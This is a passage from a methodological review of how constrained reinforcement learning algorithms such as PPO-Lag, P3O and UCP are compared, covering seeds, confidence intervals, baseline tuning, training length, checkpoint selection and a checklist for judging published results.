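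Practice since then has been uneven. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) apply a similar separation to tasks. They set the upper bound on their multiplier by a fixed rule on the training tasks and then evaluate on unseen ones, but they train with only three seeds. Moghimi and Ávila Pires train five agents per method, average each agent's results over 1,000 evaluation episodes and compute 95% intervals across the five agents.

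Their results on CarGoal1 also show why the interval has to be computed across agents. For the same method at the same limit, one table gives a cost of 11.0 ± 0.3 and another gives 11.0 ± 1.9. The wider interval is across five seeds. The narrower one probably pools all 5,000 episodes as if they were independent, though each agent produced 1,000 of them. Running more episodes gives a more precise estimate for those five agents but doesn't show how another trained agent would perform.

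### Runs that should have matched

*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence on how far constrained runs diverge. Tetteh and Fleming added a bonus to PPO-Lag's reward, calculated by a frozen image-and-text model that scores how safe each camera frame looks. They trained agents in the driving simulator MetaDrive with a cost limit of 25. Their main measure is the catastrophe rate, the share of episodes in which cost exceeds four times the limit.

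On the hardest setting, the bonus reduced the catastrophe rate from 31.6% to 19.4% over ten seeds, a drop of 12.2 percentage points (95% interval 3.2 to 21.8). Tetteh and Fleming then compared two separately trained sets of runs with the same effective configuration, and their catastrophe rates differed by 7.5, 6.8 and 8.2 points on the easy, medium and hard settings. On the four hard-setting seeds that both sets shared, the difference was 11.5 points, almost as large as the improvement from the bonus. They conclude that the direction of the effect is detectable but its size is imprecise, which seems right.

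The comparison on shared seeds suggests that reusing a seed number may not reproduce a run. MetaDrive can randomise traffic at every reset independently of the scenario seed, which may explain part of the difference. Tetteh and Fleming fixed the traffic for their evaluations.

Tetteh and Fleming also fed the image scores into the rule that updates λ, but this term changed λ by at most 0.00036 in any of 189 runs. Agents trained with and without it therefore differ by little more than chance, so comparing them gives an unplanned measurement of noise. With three seeds each on a racing task, one matched comparison gave mean costs of 40.2 and 40.7, but another gave 41.4 and 27.5. In the first comparison, the number of runs over the limit rose from two to three, although the mean hardly changed.

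They tested such differences with a permutation test, which measures how often randomly relabelling the runs would give a gap at least as large as the observed one. With three seeds per method, the six runs can be split between the two methods in 20 ways, so the one-sided p-value can't be lower than 1/20, or 0.05, however large the gap. Five seeds per method allow 252 arrangements and a minimum of about 0.004.

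Bootstrap intervals can hide this limitation. On the easy setting, with three seeds per method, the image bonus raised the catastrophe rate from 14.0% to 32.7%. The bootstrap interval for the increase, 5.3 to 35.3 points, excludes zero, but the result can't reach significance in the exact test. The interval tends to be too narrow because three runs give only ten distinct bootstrap averages, all between the lowest run and the highest.

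### Tuning the new method harder than its baselines

A group that proposes a method spends weeks tuning it but takes the baselines from a library and runs them with default settings. Those defaults suit some tasks and fail on others, so part of the measured improvement may come from the extra tuning.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) introduce IP3O in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. IP3O is a version of PPO that uses a penalty in place of the Lagrange multiplier λ. The penalty also gives the agent a small bonus for staying below the limit, and the setting α controls how large that bonus can get. They used α = 0.5 on the velocity tasks, 0.1 on the navigation tasks and 1.0 on Bullet-Safety-Gym. They adapted the eight constrained baselines from OmniSafe and describe no search over the baselines' settings.

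The IP3O paper studied α on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, which are also among the tasks in its main results. With α at 0.5, IP3O met the limit with a reasonable return. At 0.1 it earned more but often broke the limit. The paper uses 0.1 on the navigation tasks and reports frequent violations there, alongside much better returns. IP3O may well be a good method, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of choosing α for each suite. A fair test would also try three λ learning rates for PPO-Lag and select one per suite. The 2026 ADRC paper has the same imbalance, because it searches for the best settings for its own method and uses OmniSafe defaults for the rest.

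Moghimi and Ávila Pires tuned their method, UCP, and the OmniSafe baselines in the same way. They searched three discount factors and three critic learning rates and kept the best settings for each group of tasks. UCP trains one SAC-based agent to handle a range of cost budgets by giving it the remaining budget as an input. The default settings usually worked best, but normalising cost helped the off-policy baselines on the Push and Button tasks, so they used it for those baselines there.

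UCP and the baselines were still treated differently in two ways, both of which Moghimi and Ávila Pires disclose. First, after training, they chose UCP's evaluation budget for each task from four options, provided that cost stayed below 25 with 95% confidence. The baselines had no such choice. This mainly affects the velocity tasks, because on the navigation tasks they report the usual budget of 25. Second, on the navigation tasks only, UCP trains its critics on ten-step returns, so each target sums ten observed rewards before relying on a prediction. OmniSafe doesn't offer this.

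Their ablation suggests that the base learner matters a lot. It includes a plain Lagrangian agent with the same kind of critics but no budget input, which is close to a well-equipped SAC-Lag.

| Method on CarGoal1 | Return | Cost | Episodes over 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCP | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9% |
| Plain Lagrangian version | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29% |

Both agents are feasible, so the benchmark's usual rule ranks the plain version first. UCP's advantage on this task is that it exceeds the budget in far fewer episodes. Its large lead in return over the OmniSafe baselines therefore probably comes mostly from the base learner's critics, ten-step returns and other settings.

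Small differences between versions of a baseline can reverse a result. On the racing task, Tetteh and Fleming's method had a catastrophe rate of 8.0%. That was 5.5 points worse than a PPO-Lag baseline with matching settings (2.5%, two seeds), but 10.3 points better than a PPO-Lag baseline with a different initial λ, a different number of update iterations and different seeds (18.3%, three seeds). Tetteh and Fleming treat the comparison as uninformative about safety, though a paper with only the second baseline could have presented it as a success.

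Equal tuning needn't take much compute. Eimer and colleagues gave three automatic search methods the equivalent of ten full training runs each and repeated every search five times. One method, DEHB, tries many configurations in short runs and continues only the promising ones. Tuning PPO on the Acrobot task, where lower is better, it scored between 71 and 72, while the best single run in a sweep of 125 scored 81. The other methods were less reliable. When random search tuned three settings of SAC on the Pendulum task, it averaged 401 with a standard deviation of 363, so how good a baseline looks can depend on the luck of a single search.

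Ten tuning runs per method and task take as much compute as a final comparison with ten seeds. A group without enough compute for both can tune on fewer tasks, as long as it tunes every method on the same ones.

In a constrained problem, the search also needs a rule for comparing configurations. Picking the highest return among configurations with a mean cost under 25 favours those whose cost was low by luck, and these will often break the limit on fresh seeds. Requiring a mean cost of 20 or less during tuning would reduce the problem, provided the same margin applies to the baselines.

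### How long the agents train

Training lengths in the literature differ by a factor of ten or more, even on the same tasks.

| Source | Timesteps per run | Seeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tetteh and Fleming, MetaDrive | 1 million | 3, 5 or 10 |
| Moghimi and Ávila Pires | 1 million or 3 million | 5 |
| Hazra and colleagues | 2.5 million | not in their list of settings |
| OmniSafe on-policy benchmark | 10 million | 5 |
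| Spoor and colleagues | 35 million | 10 |

On the Ant velocity task, every on-policy safe algorithm in OmniSafe's benchmark kept its mean cost under 25 after 10 million steps. Hazra and colleagues ran versions of the same code for 2.5 million steps and found that two of those algorithms, FOCOPS and PCPO (a variant of CPO), struggled to reach a feasible policy on Ant. Both studies used 500 epochs, so methods with a λ updated it the same number of times, but each epoch in the shorter runs had 5,000 steps instead of 20,000. That is five full-length episodes instead of 20, which doubles the noise in the cost measurement these algorithms use. The shorter runs may have stopped too early, or the smaller batches may have made the algorithms worse. A run with 2,000 epochs of 5,000 steps would distinguish these explanations.

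Training length also matters when λ updates slowly. On PointGoal1 with a cost limit of 10, Spoor and colleagues' PID agents were still far over the limit after 35 million steps, probably because λ was too low. At the rate their final cost implies, λ would have needed about 42 million steps to reach the fixed value chosen for that case. A 500-million-step run with the same batch size has 25,000 updates and would probably have ended within the limit. The same algorithm with the same settings could therefore appear unsafe in a paper that uses short runs and safe in one that uses long runs.

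Runs of 500 million steps are realistic mainly in GPU simulators such as CRAX, because one would take about 330 core-hours at the speed of Spoor and colleagues' experiments. Such long runs also make violations during training harder to ignore. An agent that stays exactly at the limit of 25 throughout accumulates 250,000 unsafe steps in a 10-million-step run and 12.5 million in a 500-million-step run.

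A short run's result can't always be read from the early part of a longer run's learning curve. If the learning rate or the action noise shrinks on a schedule tied to the total run length, the two runs train under different settings. For example, the learning rate is still high 10 million steps into a 35-million-step run, but almost zero at the end of a 10-million-step run. Groups that want results at two lengths have to train at both or use settings that don't depend on the total length.

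### Which policy the table describes

Even a single finished run can support different conclusions. The table shows five invented checkpoints, evenly spaced over the last 5% of a run whose cost is still oscillating.

| Checkpoint | Return | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24 | 38 |
| 2 | 21 | 29 |
| 3 | 18 | 22 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 |
| 5 (final) | 23 | 30 |

Averaging the last 5% of training gives a return of 19.6 at a cost of 25.0, which is just feasible. The final policy has a return of 23 at a cost of 30, which is infeasible. The best feasible checkpoint has a return of 18 at a cost of 22. Selecting the checkpoint with the highest return, as ordinary reinforcement learning code often does, would give a return of 24 at a cost of 38.

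The average doesn't describe any policy that could be deployed, since each of the five policies behaves differently. The best checkpoint can be deployed, but choosing it by measured cost introduces the same selection bias as choosing settings on the test seeds. Researchers can select a checkpoint on one set of episodes and then evaluate it on new ones. They should also use the same selection rule for the baselines, because it helps unstable methods most.

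Results from a separate evaluation can differ widely from the training logs. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) built a set of operations research tasks, such as scheduling power plants and managing inventory, and ran eight of OmniSafe's safe algorithms on them with a cost limit of 25. They compared the average over the final training epoch with the average over ten evaluation episodes, and called a gap significant if it exceeded both 100 in absolute terms and 30% of the training figure.

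| Task | Algorithms with a significant cost gap |
| --- | --- |
| Inventory management | P3O |
| Maintenance scheduling, deterministic | P3O, FOCOPS |
| Maintenance scheduling, random failures | P3O, FOCOPS |
| Power plant scheduling | SAC-Lag |
| Grid storage | SAC-Lag, SAC with PID |
| Blending | P3O, FOCOPS |

P3O, a penalty-based version of PPO, has a gap on four tasks, while CPO and TRPO-Lag have none. However, the test's threshold for a gap is 100, four times the cost limit, so an algorithm with a cost of 20 in training and 110 in evaluation would go from feasible to badly unsafe without appearing in the table.

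Ramanujam and colleagues don't isolate the cause. One possible cause is the action noise that agents use in training and that many evaluation scripts remove. They note that on these tasks a small change in an action can abruptly make a schedule infeasible, so removing the noise could change cost a lot. They also report small standard deviations on the deterministic tasks. Ten evaluation episodes of one deterministic policy on a deterministic task are identical, so a small spread across them doesn't show how a different training run would behave.

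Logged return can also mislead. In one set of Tetteh and Fleming's runs on the racing task, the logged return over the last ten epochs was 31.8, but the same agents had a return of 0.06 when evaluated without the image bonus. None of the policies that Tetteh and Fleming evaluated on that task completed one stage of the route, and those with lower costs had mostly just driven less.

### What to report

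For the Button1 example, a checkable results row might be "mean cost 27.0, 95% interval 21.0 to 33.0, 4 of 10 runs under the limit, 35 million steps, final policy, 100 new evaluation episodes per run". The usual "27.0 ± 8.4" leaves out most of this, and the ± is ambiguous. For three runs with a standard deviation of 8.39, the number after ± could be 8.39, 6.85 if the code divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of two, 4.84 for the standard error, or 20.8 for the 95% margin of error.

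- **Per-seed results.** A file with the return and cost of every run lets readers recompute the verdict for another limit or tolerance. It should include the runs that crashed. One of Tetteh and Fleming's 20 evaluated runs on the racing task saved only its initial checkpoint, and they say that their averages leave it out.
- **The share of feasible runs.** This separates a method whose runs all end near 24 from one that alternates between 5 and 43. The share is a rough number, since 4 of 10 is compatible with a true rate between about 17% and 69%.
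- **An interval across training runs**, with the method of calculation. Fifteen or more seeds on two tasks may be worth more than five seeds on six.
- **The tuning budget for every method**, including baselines: the settings searched, the number of configurations, the seeds and tasks used for the search, and the training length.
- **The training length and the reporting rule**, with the number of evaluation episodes and whether the actions were noisy or deterministic.

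A paper that reports cost intervals can call a method feasible if its whole interval lies below the limit, infeasible if it all lies above, and undecided otherwise. Spoor and colleagues' PID agents on Button1, with a mean cost of 24.85 and an interval from about 18.8 to 30.9, are undecided, although a pass-or-fail rule based on the mean counts them as feasible. Moghimi and Ávila Pires already require the whole interval to lie below the limit when they choose UCP's budget.

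Under the strict version of the rule, a method with ten seeds and a spread of 8.39 needs a measured cost of about 19 to count as feasible at a limit of 25, which favors caution over return. A small tolerance, such as 5% of the limit, keeps the rule from rejecting a method like gradient ascent on PointGoal1, whose interval of 25.1 to 25.9 is entirely above the limit, but by an amount that few users would care about. Either way, the group should choose the rule before it sees the results.

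## Judging a published comparison, with a worked example

Few papers report everything needed to check their results, so readers usually have to judge a comparison with some details missing. PPO-Lag on the Goal task with the Point robot is a good test case. Three papers report results for it at level 1 with a cost limit of 25, and their returns range from 13 to 34 at almost the same cost.

### Four results for PPO-Lag on the Goal task

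The table compares those three results with a fourth from Wagner and colleagues, who ran only level 2 and set the limit to 0. In the first column, the cost and training length come from the OmniSafe preprint. The return, seeds and network come from OmniSafe's documentation, and the λ settings are the defaults listed in the 2026 ADRC paper.

| | Ji and colleagues | Spoor and colleagues | Tomilin and colleagues | Wagner and colleagues |
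| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | SafetyPointGoal1-v0 | SafetyPointGoal1-v0 | CRAX Point Goal, level 1 | Safety-Gymnasium Point Goal, level 2 |
| Return | 12.96 | 22.83 | 34.3 | 2.8 |
| Cost | 25.80 | 25.52 | 24.9 | 42 |
| Limit | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Library | OmniSafe | OmniSafe | CRAX | SafePO |
| Timesteps | 10 million | 35 million | 500 million | 20 million |
| Seeds | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
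| λ: start, rate | 0.001, 0.035 | 1, 0.035 | 0, 3 (on cost per step) | SafePO defaults (0.001, 0.035) |
| Policy network | 2 layers of 64 | 2 layers of 512 | 4 layers of 32 | 2 layers of 64 |
| What the figure averages | probably 50 episodes | last 5% of training | 128 episodes of the final policy, or training episodes | last 50 training episodes |

The first two columns use the same library, task and limit, yet the return in the second is 76% higher. Spoor and colleagues trained for 3.5 times as long, used much wider networks, started λ at 1 and rescaled the cost gradient. Any of these differences could have raised the return.

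Plain PPO earned 25.44 in OmniSafe's benchmark, and the highest return in the Spoor study's results for this task was 24.73, at a cost of 30.84. The two base learners could therefore probably reach similar returns, and the gap probably comes from how well each setup learned under the constraint. Training length is unlikely to be the whole cause, because OmniSafe's TRPO-Lag earned 18.51 at a cost of 22.98 in the same 10 million steps. But neither paper changes these settings one at a time, so a reader can't tell how much each one contributes to the gap. Running OmniSafe's defaults for 35 million steps would measure the effect of training length.

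The close agreement between the two costs, 25.80 and 25.52, is weak evidence that the setups behave alike. Their standard deviations are 34.99 and 0.56, which almost certainly measure different things. An episode's cost on these tasks is a whole number, so the mean of 50 episodes is a multiple of 0.02. All 96 navigation costs that Ji and colleagues list for four base learners and eight safe algorithms are multiples of 0.02. Each is most likely a mean over ten episodes from each of five seeds, with 34.99 as the spread between single episodes. The standard error is then at least about 5, so the true cost could lie anywhere from 16 to 36, and the result doesn't show whether PPO-Lag met the limit.

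The 0.56 is the spread between ten agents' averages, each over about 1,750 episodes. The update rule also helps keep those averages close to the limit of 25. Under plain gradient ascent, λ adds up the excess cost, so an average excess of 5 over the last 88 updates would have raised λ by about 15. An average close to the limit therefore mostly shows that λ had stopped changing.

CRAX's 34.3 comes from a different version of the task, where plain PPO has a cost of 100.4, compared with 55.72 in OmniSafe's benchmark. The raw returns therefore aren't comparable, but a reader can still compare each return as a fraction of plain PPO's. PPO-Lag kept 94% of plain PPO's return in CRAX and 51% in OmniSafe, perhaps because it trained 50 times as long in CRAX.

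The reporting rule for the CRAX figure is unclear. The main text describes 128 evaluation episodes of the final policy, while an appendix describes sums from training episodes. The choice of rule probably doesn't matter on Point Goal, where a separate three-seed run with the same settings gave 34.5. On Reacher Reach, where a two-link arm must avoid hazards, PPO-Lag's return was 56.8 in the three-seed run and 100.2 in the main results. All five methods that appear in both sets scored higher in the main results. Chance would rarely produce the same ordering for all five, but a difference in reporting rule could, for example if one set used noisy actions and the other used noise-free actions.

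### P3O in OmniSafe and in CRAX

P3O adds a penalty to PPO's objective when the predicted cost exceeds the limit. In OmniSafe's benchmark, its returns on the eight navigation tasks range from −2.06 to 1.60, and its mean cost is above 25 on all of them. But in CRAX, it is one of the two strongest baselines. The table covers all eight CRAX tasks at three levels, or 24 settings. A method wins a setting if it has the highest return among those with a cost below 25.

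| Method | How it handles cost | Wins | Settings with cost below 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P3O | penalty that adapts to violations | 8 | 17 |
| FOCOPS | constrained policy update | 6 | 20 |
| CRPO | improves reward or cuts cost, depending on the current cost | 3 | 14 |
| PPO-Lag | λ by gradient ascent | 2 | 23 |
| PPO | ignores it | 2 | 3 |
| PPO with PID | λ by PID | 1 | 19 |
| PPOCost | subtracts cost from reward | 1 | 12 |
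| PPO with Sauté | adds the remaining budget to the state | 1 | 6 |

The two benchmarks' results differ less than their rankings do. Seven of P3O's eight wins in CRAX are on locomotion tasks, and OmniSafe's implementation of P3O also did acceptably on locomotion, with a cost under 25 on four of the six velocity tasks. On CRAX's Goal, Push and Circle tasks, P3O exceeded the cost limit in seven of nine settings, though never by more than 4.

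Some of the eight wins also mean little. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, where a six-legged robot must walk with most of its feet off the ground, P3O won with a return of 0.1 against 0.0 for the other feasible methods. On level 1 of Walker Pathway, plain PPO was already under the limit, so P3O's higher return there isn't a result about safety.

The remaining conflict is on Point Goal, where P3O earned 1.60 in OmniSafe and 33.6 in CRAX. CRAX's penalty weight starts at 0.01 and grows by 10% after each violation, so it takes 49 violations in a row to reach 1. This slow growth gives the agent time to learn the task first. It also fits the finding by Tomilin and colleagues that P3O learned quickly and, on nearly every level 1 task with violations, exceeded the limit during training by more than the three other methods they compared.

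The starting weight alone probably isn't the cause, since CRAX's P3O earned about 34 on Point Goal whether the weight started at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. Other possible causes include the rule for changing the weight, 50 times more training, the difficulty of the layout, and an error in OmniSafe's code. P3O also did badly on navigation in SafePO, with a return of 0.05 and a cost of 36 on level 2 of Point Goal in tests by Wagner and colleagues. But SafePO shares authors with OmniSafe, so both could contain the same error.

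In OmniSafe's results for level 2 of Point Goal, P3O had a mean cost of 65.84 with a standard deviation of 195.76. Five episodes with a cost of 650 and 45 with none would give almost exactly those numbers. P3O may have failed because the robot hardly moved and occasionally came to rest in a hazard, which would produce this pattern along with a return near zero.

OmniSafe's result therefore supports the claim that its P3O, as configured, failed to learn navigation in 10 million steps. CRAX's result supports the claim that P3O with an adaptive penalty does well on CRAX's locomotion tasks after 500 million steps. Neither supports a general conclusion about P3O. If a paper reports beating P3O on Safety-Gymnasium navigation with OmniSafe's settings, the baseline it beat earned almost no reward.

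### PPO-Lag at a limit of 0 and at 25

Wagner and colleagues report that PPO-Lag often collapses to poor reward, poor safety or both, whereas in the Spoor study it finishes close to its limit on most tasks. The two papers differ in the limit (0 versus 10 or more), difficulty level, library, network width, starting λ, training length and number of seeds.

The level seems to matter at least as much as the limit. On level 2 of Point Goal, PPO-Lag had a cost of 42 under a limit of 0 in SafePO and 41.20 under a limit of 25 in OmniSafe. Both numbers are noisy, and on level 2 of Car Goal the corresponding costs were 54 and 13.82. The difference in limits can't explain that gap, because a stricter limit shouldn't raise cost. SafePO's code can keep cost within a limit, since its PPO-Lag exceeded a limit of 25 on only three of ten tasks in the Safety-Gymnasium paper.

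Hopper is the only task both papers ran, and it has no difficulty levels. PPO-Lag earned 1,683 at a limit of 25 and 890 at a limit of 0. Hopper's speed threshold allows a return of about 1,740 with no violations, so the stricter limit alone doesn't force the return to fall by half. CUP, another constrained version of PPO, earned 1,400 at a cost of 0.43 in the same set of runs. The drop must come from how PPO-Lag trains at a limit of 0, where λ can rise but never fall.

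The Spoor results point the same way, since PPO-Lag's returns on Button1 and Push1 were already close to zero at a limit of 10.

Both results can be true. The SB-TRPO paper shows that SafePO's default PPO-Lag is unreliable when the target is zero violations, mostly on hard layouts. The Spoor study shows that a wide network, balanced gradients and long training can bring PPO-Lag's final cost close to a positive limit on level 1 tasks. To test which difference matters most, a group could run the Spoor configuration on level 2 of Point Goal at limits of 0 and 25.

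### Questions to ask, in order

The early questions decide whether two numbers are comparable at all, so a reader who gets a bad answer can skip the rest.

1. Did both results come from the same task? The cost of the plain learner is the quickest check. If it differs by a factor of two, or if the levels differ, stop comparing raw returns.
2. Did both agents train under the same limit, in the same units? If not, stop ranking them, unless one agent has both the higher return and the lower cost.
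3. What does each number average, and does the ± describe seeds or episodes? If a paper doesn't make this clear, treat any claim that a method met the limit by a small margin as undecided.
4. Does a tiny difference in cost decide the winner? On level 1 of Point Goal in CRAX, FOCOPS earned 37.2 at a cost of 25.1 and PPO-Lag earned 34.3 at 24.9, so PPO-Lag won. With a tolerance of 5% on the limit, P3O keeps its eight wins across CRAX, but CRPO rises from three to five and ties with FOCOPS. Stop ranking any pair whose order depends on the tolerance.
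5. Did the baseline learn the task? Divide its return by the plain learner's. If the result is close to zero, the comparison shows only that the new method can learn. If it is well above 1, something other than the safety method differs between the runs.
6. Did both methods train for the same number of steps, and had λ settled by the end? If λ was still climbing, stop reading the final cost as a property of the algorithm.
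7. Did every method get the same tuning? If only the new one did, and its lead is smaller than the effect of one shared setting, the lead isn't evidence for the method.
8. Do the paper's own numbers agree with one another? If two tables give different results for the same run and the text doesn't explain why, use neither for a close call.

Applying the fifth question to CRAX's Point Goal results reveals a problem. Level 2 has smaller goals and more kinds of hazard than level 1, so returns should fall. They fall for plain PPO, from 36.6 to 30.0, and for four other methods, but they rise for P3O (33.6 to 64.1), FOCOPS (37.2 to 73.3) and PPO with Sauté (33.9 to 61.3).

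A constrained method can't score higher than the best unconstrained policy, so either plain PPO learned badly on level 2 or the two groups of runs used different settings. The second seems more likely to me, because the limit had no effect on PPO with Sauté there (its cost was 126.9), so it should have scored about the same as plain PPO. P3O's only navigation win, on level 3 of this task, depends on the same runs.

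### How far a shared library protects a comparison

Someone who publishes such comparisons could reply that most of these problems arise between papers, whereas within one paper every method runs on the same task with the same library, steps, seeds and limit. For example, the SB-TRPO paper takes all ten of its baselines from SafePO. If SB-TRPO does better than PPO-Lag under those conditions, a reader doesn't need to know PPO-Lag's scores in other papers.

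The reply is right about the first two questions and most of the third and sixth. A paper that runs its own baselines from one library is much better evidence than one that copies scores from earlier tables. The reply also holds for large gaps, since no plausible retuning would make plain PPO look safe on CRAX's Point Push, where its cost is 227.7.

It is weaker for rankings among the safe methods, because a shared setting can suit one method and hurt another. CRAX gives PPO-Lag, PPO with PID and P3O a clipping parameter of 0.3, while FOCOPS doesn't use one. The table shows the results on level 1 of Point Push when Tomilin and colleagues changed the parameter, with three seeds and 300 million steps.

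| Method | Return, clip 0.3 | Return, clip 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO-Lag | 25.3 | 81.2 |
| PPO with PID | 31.4 | 81.4 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 |
| FOCOPS | 50.3 | 50.3 (no clip) |

Costs stayed between 24 and 26 throughout. FOCOPS leads by a wide margin at the value used for the main results and comes last at the other. Its best setting in a longer sweep earned 71.2, still below the other three. Readers can see this reversal because Tomilin and colleagues published the sweep. Most papers don't include one, so their readers can't tell whether a ranking would hold if one shared value changed.

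A comparison within one paper supports the claim that one method beat another on the paper's tasks with the paper's settings. Extending the claim to the algorithms themselves requires a sweep over settings, or a second group finding the same result with different code.

### Conclusions that survive missing details

A good result is informative even when the paper omits details. If a PPO-Lag agent reached a return of 22.83 at a cost of 25.52 on SafetyPointGoal1-v0, then some configuration of PPO-Lag can do so. A poor result shows only that one configuration failed, and readers need to know the λ settings, network, training length and code to interpret it. When two papers report different scores for a baseline on the same task and cost limit, the higher score that meets the limit is the better guide to what the algorithm can do, provided that nobody picked it from many runs by its test score.

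Agreement across different setups is also informative, even without full details of each one. On level 1 of the Goal task, PPO-Lag finished within 1 of a cost limit of 25 in OmniSafe's benchmark, the Spoor study and CRAX. The three used different networks and training lengths, and CRAX also used different code and a different layout. The OmniSafe figure is noisy, but the other two are precise. A reader can expect PPO-Lag to end near a cost limit of 25 on tasks of this difficulty, but can't predict its return from these results.

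Suppose a new paper reports a return of 18 at a cost of 24 on SafetyPointGoal1-v0, against 13 at 26 for OmniSafe's PPO-Lag, and omits the seeds and the tuning budget. The reader can conclude that the new method reached 18 within the cost limit and did better than one default configuration of PPO-Lag. PPO-Lag has earned about 23 on the same task at almost the same cost, so the 38% improvement in the abstract doesn't measure the method's advantage over PPO-Lag. OmniSafe's TRPO-Lag had already earned 18.51 at a cost of 22.98.
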